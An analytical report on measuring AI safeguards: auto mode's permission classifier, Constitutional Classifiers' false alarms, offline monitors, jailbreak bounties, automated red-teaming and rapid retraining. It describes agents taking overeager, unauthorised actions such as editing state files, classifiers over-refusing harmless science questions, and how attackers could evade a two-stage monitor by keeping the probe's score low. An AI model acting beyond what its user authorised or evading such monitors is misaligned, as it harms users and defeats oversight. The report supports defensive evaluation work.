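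People find these cases difficult too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) had three people judge whether an agent's user had authorised each of 106 changes in synthetic office tasks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.63. They chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 changes had no clear majority for yes or no. The majority matched the benchmark's label for 72 of the other 78. For the remaining six, the benchmark's label was "unauthorised", but most raters thought the user had authorised the change.

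*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), another synthetic benchmark, reports higher agreement, at 97% in a validation sample, but warns that a person may read the limits of an instruction more narrowly than an automated judge does.

Anthropic doesn't report how well its labellers agreed, and with only 52 cases, a few wrong labels would noticeably change the miss rate. If two of the nine missed actions had been authorised, the rate would fall from 17% (9 of 52) to 14% (7 of 50).

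### An outside test on ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 synthetic tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something during these tasks. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files. A rule allows these edits before the classifier runs, so a better classifier would not catch the dangerous ones. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that record the system's state instead. On those tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions.

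Of the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, about 80 times the false positive rate that Anthropic measured on real traffic. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their miss rate and Anthropic's to the different workload, and don't think the two results conflict. They chose tasks where permission was unclear, which is also where Anthropic found its classifier weakest. Their test doesn't measure how often auto mode users set such tasks.

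### Auto mode against human approval

By August 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with several new tests. In the largest, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

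This is good evidence that people who click through dozens of requests catch very little, although testers who are not working on their own projects have less reason to be careful. The result doesn't replace the 17% miss rate, because the inserted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in most of the misses that Anthropic examined in real sessions, whether the action was acceptable depended on what the user had agreed to. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he noted that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation.

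Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The harm labels came from a model. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from differences in the users and their work.

In another test, the outside firm Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in content that the agent would read. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent, so the test provides little evidence about how much the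 classifier contributes.

The March post said the set of real overeager actions would be enlarged, but the August article gives no new miss rate on that set. The classifier has since reached many more people. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps, and noted that the published data covers only Claude Code.

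### What synthetic and real cases can establish

Real traffic is the better source for estimating a false positive rate. Nearly all of it is harmless, so a developer can easily collect 10,000 examples, and they include topics that nobody thought to put in a test. The nuclear classifier's false positives on the Middle East news did not show up in its synthetic test. Anthropic could have estimated the classifier's false positive rate later by having its staff label a random sample of live conversations about nuclear topics.

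Synthetic cases are useful for measuring misses because a developer can generate many of them, such as a thousand attempts to leak data, each with its intended label. But the average miss rate over such cases depends on the mix the developer chose. If auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions and 5.7% of data leaks, its overall miss rate is about 16% when nine in ten dangerous actions are overeager and about 7% when nine in ten are data leaks. Only real incidents can show which mix is more realistic.

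Synthetic cases are well suited to testing whether a change to a classifier helped, because the developer can run the old and new versions on the same attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

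Real harmful cases reveal mistakes that a test's author would not think to include, such as treating a vague request as consent, but measuring a miss rate takes many of them. To narrow the interval around a 17% miss rate to about five percentage points either way, Anthropic would need about 217 overeager actions, roughly four times as many as it had in March. It would also need to set aside some that nobody had used to tune the classifier.

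## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: counting false alarms on live traffic

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and has run them on its most capable models since May 2025. It has published two well-known figures for the share of ordinary traffic they refuse, 0.38% from January 2025 and 0.05% from January 2026. Anthropic presents the second as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper it comes from doesn't report checking whether the refused queries were harmless.

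### From written rules to labels

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes the constitution for a version of the classifiers that covers only chemical weapons. The constitution has two lists, harmful and harmless, and no separate class for borderline requests. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around export controls and suppliers' checks.

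The harmless list is much longer. It includes everyday chemistry, such as how soap works, and very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because the label records only whether a text breaks this one policy. Some entries seem designed to stop the classifier from reacting to single words. For example, the list includes "increasing concentration when working", which shares a word with the harmful list's entry on concentrating a chemical agent.

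Anthropic turns the lists into training data in five steps.

1. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests that cover the entries on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. A language model removes any accidental refusals.
4. Further processing varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
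5. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the result, together with a fixed pool of harmless requests that contractors supplied.

The rules that generated the examples also determine their labels, so large datasets can be built without anyone reading each example. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that an early dataset for biological weapons had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful.

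Sharma and colleagues report that including examples from the harmless list also improved the classifier's robustness to attacks by over 40%. Without these examples, the classifier probably gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and more attacks get through.

### How wrong labels get in

A generated example can fail to match the rule it came from. The model may refuse, go off topic or write something milder than intended, and the text would still carry the label "harmful". Rewriting can also disguise a request so heavily that the original question is lost.

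Automated attacks caused the clearest trouble. Anthropic had a model write jailbreaks and kept those that drew harmful replies, but many of the replies didn't answer the question the attack was supposed to ask. Classifiers trained on all of these attacks refused too many harmless prompts, so Anthropic then kept only attacks whose replies overlapped sufficiently with an unguarded model's answer. When Anthropic used attacks and matching harmless examples, they generally made up less than 2% of the training data, so a small batch of bad labels may be enough to make a classifier worse. Many of the harmless examples were so close to the prohibited topics that they made the data noisier, and Anthropic left this whole source out of the chemical-weapons version.

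Language models did much of this filtering. Sharma and colleagues don't report that people relabeled a random sample under the constitution, so the label error rate is unknown.

Other false alarms come from the rules. Anthropic decided to treat any attempt to teach Claude a cipher as harmful, whatever the message contains, because attackers use ciphers to hide requests from the classifiers. If a teacher taught Claude a code invented for a children's puzzle, the classifiers would be following the policy correctly by blocking the request. The request is harmless, but relabelling it under the same policy would still mark it as harmful.

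### Setting the threshold

A classifier trained on data in which half the examples are harmful will overstate the risk in live traffic, where harm is much rarer, so the developer has to choose the threshold using more realistic traffic.

Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, because one classifier read the user's input and another read Claude's output as it appeared. They tried many combinations and chose the one that caught the most attacks within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for conversations with several turns, and could be at most 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, whose requests only seem harmful, it could rise by at most 5 points. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

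| Thresholds | WildChat, several turns (limit 0.5) | WildChat, single questions (limit 5) | OR-Bench (limit 5) | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8% | 4% | 9% | 98% |
| Medium | 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 95% |
| High | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 85% |

The low thresholds break two of the limits, so the developer would choose the medium ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for several later systems, Anthropic set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. The paper calls this a refusal rate in some places and a false positive rate in others. The two are the same only if WildChat contains no real requests for weapons. Any such requests that the classifier refuses count toward the 0.1%, which pushes the threshold higher than it needs to be.

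The refusal rate on WildChat only roughly predicted the rate on production traffic. Two systems calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

### The January 2025 figure

Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The 95% Wilson interval for 19 in 5,000 is 0.24% to 0.59%.

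Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post about the paper, said the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. A test that treats the refusal rates with and without classifiers as coming from two separate samples can easily give that result. A classifier can only add refusals to those the model already makes, so if the researchers used the same conversations and replies for both rates, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, and the increase is clearly above zero.

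The 0.38% also applies to a narrow policy that covers only chemical weapons. An early prototype covering all CBRN weapons refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Under the same broad constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74%, more than four times the chemical weapons figure.

The classifiers blocked chemistry conversations far more often than average. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They also blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Exam questions are better evidence of false positives than live traffic, because one can reasonably assume they are harmless. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't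 good enough at chemistry.

The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of 1,000 exchanges. The exchanges averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so nearly all of the extra cost came from processing the input a second time.

### A cheap first stage

The next version replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads Claude's reply together with the user's request. It is harder to fool with code words, because the request often explains them, but it used 50% more computation than the pair. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation by putting a lighter classifier in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes on only suspicious ones. The lighter classifier's false alarms therefore use some extra computation but don't lead directly to a refusal.

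If the cheap stage costs c₁ per exchange, the strong stage costs c₂, and a share f of traffic goes on to the strong stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

In the first version of this design, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the strong one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the strong stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this design takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so reducing its compute was the obvious next step.

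The final system uses a linear probe, which takes almost no computation to run. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average computation to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure. This matches the eightfold saving the paper reports. The paper also lists the final system's compute overhead as 3.5%, which means 3.5% of the older pair of classifiers' overhead, not 3.5% more computation than Claude uses alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

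When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both stages' scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are log-odds, so a positive score means "more likely harmful than not". If the probe gives +2 and the strong classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. Combining the two helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

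Training the probe raised a new labelling problem because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the text as it appears. Suppose two users open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the places where the probe scored harm as most likely, so such openings had little effect on training. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd word wouldn't cause a flag.

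The probe learned from another classifier's scores instead of the original synthetic labels, so it could repeat that classifier's mistakes. However, training on the original labels gave similar performance.

### One month in shadow mode

Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording which queries it would have refused. The probe would have escalated about 5.5% of queries, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those escalated.

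The paper doesn't say how many queries the test covered. The margin of error is probably small, since even one million queries would give an interval of about 0.046% to 0.054%. It is less certain which traffic the figure describes. Sonnet 4.5 already had live classifiers, and the paper doesn't say how the test counted exchanges they had stopped. The main text also attributes the 0.05% to the month in shadow mode, but an appendix says the refusal rates of all four systems come from their first week on production traffic.

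| System | Cost relative to the older pair | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's blog post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, the drop from the older pair to the final system is only 32%, and the final system refuses more often than the two versions before it. Those comparisons are rough too, because the table doesn't show that the systems handled similar traffic.

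The 0.38% and 0.05% rates may not be directly comparable, because the earlier test counted conversations and the later one counted queries. If a query is a single message and a conversation contains five, a refusal rate of 0.05% per message could mean that up to 0.25% of conversations include a refusal, which would make the improvement smaller than it looks. But the earlier test, from 2025, covered only chemical weapons, so the improvement could also be larger.

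### From refusals to false positives

To turn a refusal rate into a false positive rate, a developer needs to know what share of the refused queries were harmful. If B is the refusal rate, q is that share and π is the prevalence of harm, then

false positive rate = B × (1 − q) / (1 − π)

Harmful queries are rare, so the denominator is almost 1 and can be ignored. The result depends on q:

| Share of refused queries that were harmful | False positive rate |
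|---|---|
| None | 0.050% |
| 16%, as in the example of a million conversations | 0.042% |
| 50% | 0.025% |
| 90% | 0.005% |

Anthropic treats every refusal as a mistake, so 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate for this traffic. If some of the refusals were correct, the true rate is lower than the figure in Anthropic's blog post.

Earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues on classifiers that use less compute assumed that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic. That was reasonable for estimating compute use, but treating refusals as false alarms requires harmful queries to be rare even compared with refusals. This becomes less safe to assume as a classifier improves and refuses less traffic. When the prototype refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic, almost all of those refusals must have been mistakes. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 queries per million,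 just 250 correctly blocked queries per million would make up half of all refusals.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers and twofold since May, but it didn't give the underlying rates. The refusal rates fit both claims, since 0.38% is ten times 0.038% and 0.073% is about twice 0.038%. If Anthropic used those rates, it was already counting every refusal as a false positive.

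A low average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a few users. Suppose the system refuses 0.05% of all queries. If 1% of queries concern chemistry or biology and they account for all the refusals, the system refuses 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but they give no figure.

### Reading a sample of the refusals

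A fairly small review would settle much of this. Suppose reviewers read 400 randomly chosen refusals and judge 100 of them harmful. The harmful share is then 25%, with a Wilson interval of 21% to 29%, and the false positive rate is between 0.035% and 0.040%. Shadow mode makes the review easier because Claude answered in full unless another safeguard intervened, so reviewers can see what the user would have received.

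Reviewers would need to record whether each refusal was correct under the written policy and whether the request was dangerous. If the policy calls for blocking a harmless cipher puzzle, training the classifier to follow the policy more accurately would not fix that refusal.

The topics of the mistaken refusals also matter. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding categories that the classifier refused too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining. They could not have identified these categories from the refusal rate alone.

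### Why a low refusal rate says nothing about misses

Two classifiers can have the same refusal rate but very different recall. In a million queries, 100 of them harmful, each classifier might refuse 500, a rate of 0.05%. If one stops 95 harmful queries and 405 harmless ones, its recall is 95%. If the other stops 5 harmful queries and 495 harmless ones, its recall is 5%.

Reviewing refused queries would show a difference between the two classifiers, since 19% of the queries the first refuses are harmful, compared with 1% for the second. But like any review of flagged items, it would not show how many harmful queries the system allowed.

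The two-stage design makes it more important to search the allowed traffic as well. In the shadow test, the probe alone cleared about 94.5% of queries, which never reached the stronger classifier. An attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low doesn't need to get past the second stage. Anthropic tests for such attacks by paying people to try to break the system, and runs more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks that the live ones missed.

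## Finding what the classifiers miss: offline monitors, bounties and rapid retraining

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how it planned to find attacks that got past them: offline monitors that scan stored conversations, bounties for outsiders who break the classifiers, threat intelligence from forums and black markets, and its own tests.

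Anthropic worries less about single missed messages than about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. One missed message helps little with that, but a universal jailbreak keeps providing answers until Anthropic blocks it. Anthropic therefore needs to know how many universal jailbreaks exist and how long each stays usable. It accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from a model.

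### Where each source of evidence falls short

An offline monitor can be slower and more capable than a live classifier because no user is waiting for it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company uses its monitors to estimate how often attacks get past the live classifiers and how often those classifiers raise false alarms. The monitors can't stop an answer that the user has already read, and they can search only the conversations that Anthropic has stored. They may also share the live classifiers' mistakes. If Anthropic based both on the same written rules, both could miss a route to a weapon that the rules don't mention.

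In the bounty programme, Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many questions it works on and how good the answers are. Each valid submission proves that the classifiers miss something, but a month without submissions is only weak evidence that they miss nothing, because it may only mean that few people tried. Participants work on a fixed set of test questions, and Sharma and colleagues found that some are easier to jailbreak than others.

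Anthropic also pays specialist firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen access keys from organisations it has exempted from the classifiers. These searches can find jailbreaks that the monitors missed, but not ones that their inventors keep secret. Anthropic thinks a lone attacker is unlikely to find a good jailbreak long before bounty participants and hobbyists do.

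Internal tests are the easiest to repeat, but they mostly cover attacks that Anthropic already knows. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions to make 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of them. Because the examples share so few questions, the results are far from independent. In another test, Anthropic reused attacks that had drawn detailed answers in an earlier bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for an older system. But the people who wrote the attacks had been trying to beat an early version, and might have found other ways past the new one.

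Comparing the jailbreaks found by offline monitors with those found by bounty participants gives a rough estimate of how many both miss. Suppose the monitors find 12 distinct jailbreaks in three months and bounty participants report 10, with 6 appearing in both sets. The participants found half of the jailbreaks that the monitors found. If they also found half of all jailbreaks, there are about 20 in total, and 4 remain unknown. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but an easy jailbreak is likely to turn up in both, so the true number is probably higher.

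### Using bounty traffic to test the monitors

Anthropic can use bounty traffic to measure its monitors' recall, because it knows that people are attacking and can check which attempts succeeded. It planned to run the monitors on this traffic continuously to see how well they spot people who get past the live classifiers. The published report doesn't include results from this check.

Suppose bounty participants produce 40 successful jailbreaks and the monitors flag 36. The monitors' estimated recall is 90%, with a Wilson interval of 77% to 96%. If the monitors find 18 confirmed breaches in a month of ordinary traffic, the estimated total for that month is 18/0.9, or 20 breaches.

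This calculation assumes that real attackers behave like bounty participants, who want Anthropic to see their successes because they are paid for them. Attackers who fear losing their accounts may try harder to hide. If the monitors catch only 30% of these attackers' jailbreaks, the 18 confirmed breaches imply 60 in total. Bounty traffic also can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms, since almost none of it is ordinary use.

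### How hard the classifiers were to break

In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier set of classifiers, which covered chemical weapons. The classifiers protected a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four each spent at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

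The average of 50 hours leaves out everyone who failed. If the other 335 people spent ten hours each, the total effort comes to nearly 900 hours per complete success. Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 is worth $520 an hour to a skilled person who needs 50 hours. At 900 hours per success, it is worth about $29 an hour to someone who doesn't know whether they will succeed. Anthropic planned to watch for universal jailbreaks on sale for more than it pays, which could draw people away from the bounty.

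Anthropic invited 405 people to an earlier test, and participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. By the rule of three, this suggests a rate below one per 1,000 hours, but only for those classifiers and similar attackers. Anthropic warns that its production classifiers may be easier to break because they are smaller and have a lower target for false positives.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they help an attacker. In one trial, Anthropic asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight used only internet search, eight used Claude without safeguards, and eight used Claude with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, despite having an extra day, while the group without safeguards did significantly better than both. With eight people per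 group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against applying the result to other jailbreaks. Still, the result suggests that counting every bypass equally would overstate the harm.

### Automated attackers against bounty participants

By 2026 Anthropic had an automated system that searched for jailbreaks. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison used the same eight questions on three generations of classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

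智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers Anthropic's later announcement of the system, which is called Anvil and runs on Claude. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. If this bounty was part of the comparison, Anvil may have needed only a weak jailbreak to win on each of the remaining four questions. In a separate security test, Anvil found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

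The 24 pairs are probably not independent, since one method may work on several questions or on successive classifiers. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and it doesn't say in its roadmap whether Anvil had more access to the classifiers than the participants did. Deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

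The result still weakens the case that a bounty with few successful submissions proves a classifier is strong. On nearly every question, an automated search found a more serious jailbreak within two days than any participant had submitted. A bounty shows what one group of people found for the time and money on offer. A successful submission sets an upper limit on the effort needed to break the classifier, and attackers with better tools may need much less. A bounty that nobody wins doesn't set a lower limit that holds for automated attacks.

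An automated search for jailbreaks is easier than a bounty to turn into a regular measurement. A developer can run the search with the same budget against every new classifier and record how long it takes to find the first serious jailbreak, whereas bounty participants change and the experienced ones improve. But if the developer trains the classifier on the jailbreaks the search finds and then tests it with the same search, the score may improve more than the protection against other attackers. Bounties provide an independent check on this and give people a reason to report jailbreaks they might otherwise sell.

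### Retraining from a few examples

A developer that finds a jailbreak has to block it without waiting for thousands of similar attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested ways to do this with as few as one example. Their most effective method has four steps.

1. Take a successful jailbreak from each known kind of attack.
2. Have a language model write variants of it that ask for different harmful things, up to 1,000 for each kind.
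3. Train the classifier on these variants together with harmless queries.
4. Reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

The researchers tried this with six kinds of attack on three models. After one example of each kind, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for altered versions. The average success rate over both groups was 12% without the generated variants and about 1.3% with the full number of them.

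Refusals of harmless WildChat queries rose only slightly, but refusals of other harmless queries may have risen more, because the retraining had used WildChat queries as its harmless examples. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. In their benchmark, another model did this. If the offline monitors miss an attack and nobody reports it, the developer has no example to train on.

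Anthropic tested the approach on about 16,000 prompts that people had written to attack its classifiers. It split them by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting by date makes this a harder test than a random split, which would have put many near-copies of the same attempt in both halves, but the same people may have used similar methods before and after the dividing date. The later attackers were also trying to beat the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how quickly they would have found a way past the new one. The reduction is much closer to Peng and colleagues' result for altered attacks than to their result for attacks of the same kind, and is similar in size to the improvement Piet and colleagues got from weekly retraining.

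After retraining, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of the biology questions in GPQA, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had started to block more general biology, and expects that training on more harmless examples of advanced biology would help. It doesn't report the number of questions, and in a set of 100 the increase would be only three or four, which could be chance. But if retraining against each new jailbreak added another 3.6 points, five rounds would raise the rate from 17.9% to about 36%. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after training, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this, so some of the improvement in recall may have come simply from blocking more.

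The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic said its quicker fixes often take one to ten days in all. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If Anthropic needs eight days to notice and fix each jailbreak, that estimate holds only if new ones appear no more than once every 40 to 80 days. Faster training would save little time if most of the eight days are spent noticing the jailbreak and deploying the fix. Peng and colleagues add that rapid retraining is a poor defence where a single answer can cause serious damage.

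### Finding errors by topic

Retraining helps with attacks that someone has already noticed. But a classifier may make the same mistake across a whole topic without anyone noticing, especially if staff read few conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic looked for such mistakes with a tool that groups conversations.

Clio has a language model summarise each conversation without private details. It then groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. In ordinary research, Clio also discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any description that contains private information. Staff can then study what people use Claude for without reading their conversations.

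To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. Groups with many flags but low ratings probably contained false positives, and groups with high ratings but few flags probably contained misses.

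The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a group of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

These percentages don't measure recall, because the model's rating served as the correct answer and nobody confirmed that every conversation in those groups broke the rules. Users in the missed conversations didn't necessarily receive anything harmful either, since Claude may have refused. Clio is more useful for deciding where to collect careful labels than for estimating an error rate.

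Clio is also of little use for rare dangers. Tamkin and colleagues say that it can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. If 100 weapons requests are scattered through a million conversations, they will barely change the average of any group. Privacy protections are also weaker when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, because it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

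### How long to keep conversations

Offline monitors and Clio need stored conversations, but many businesses have agreements that bar AI companies from storing their data. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos models for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements for those models and that customers could not opt out. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock blocks requests to models that require retention unless the customer's account allows it.

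Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives reasons for storing data. An attacker can spread a project over many sessions and accounts, and a system that deletes each exchange after checking it can't connect them. Some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, so a trusted customer's traffic can include an attacker's. Stored data also lets a developer search for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak.

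Even 30 days of storage is short for the slow weapons projects that Anthropic worries about most. If someone asks one dangerous question a week for three months, the store never contains more than about five of the 13 questions.

Privacy is a strong reason not to keep more data. Almost all stored conversations are harmless, but any of them can leak, and courts can demand them. Businesses also hold privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information and drug-safety reports, and rules often restrict who may see them. A company that lets another supplier store such data may have to change its contracts and notify its customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also mentions concerns about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

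Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse. These systems send any flags to the customer's staff for review, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers must still store data for monitoring, and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

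Anthropic planned to roll this out in phases from autumn 2026. Until a customer can switch to it, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible organisations to use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with no data retention. The live classifiers still check their traffic, but the offline monitors have nothing to search afterwards.

An estimate of misses from offline monitoring covers only the customers whose data Anthropic keeps. Suppose Anthropic stores 80% of its traffic and finds 20 breaches there. If breaches are equally common in the other 20%, it contains about five more. But the rate may differ, since zero-retention customers include banks and law firms with unusual uses, and an attacker with stolen credentials might choose their accounts because nobody can search the conversations later.

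Storage under the customer's control would let the monitors search this traffic again, but the customer's staff would decide which flags were correct. Anthropic would learn the monitors' precision only if customers told it. Customers could report how many flags they reviewed and how many they upheld without sharing any conversations.

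## Claude Fable 5: a deliberately broad filter narrowed after launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the model's classifiers to block almost all questions about biology. It then narrowed the filter, and by November it had announced three rounds of reductions in blocking, each with a percentage. The percentages measure different things, and Anthropic gave no matching figures for how many harmful requests get through.

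### The safety margin

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers, as Claude Mythos 5, to vetted organisations with fewer safeguards. At launch, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported from early data that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

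This figure covers all topics and counts sessions, which can contain dozens of requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's January classifiers refused.

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research outside that set, and the new models were better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

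Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains which requests the company wants its cyber classifiers to block. These include clearly harmful requests, ambiguous requests that could serve either attack or defence, and a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The case for a margin rests on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful, answering a harmful request does damage H, and blocking a harmless one costs c. Blocking is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

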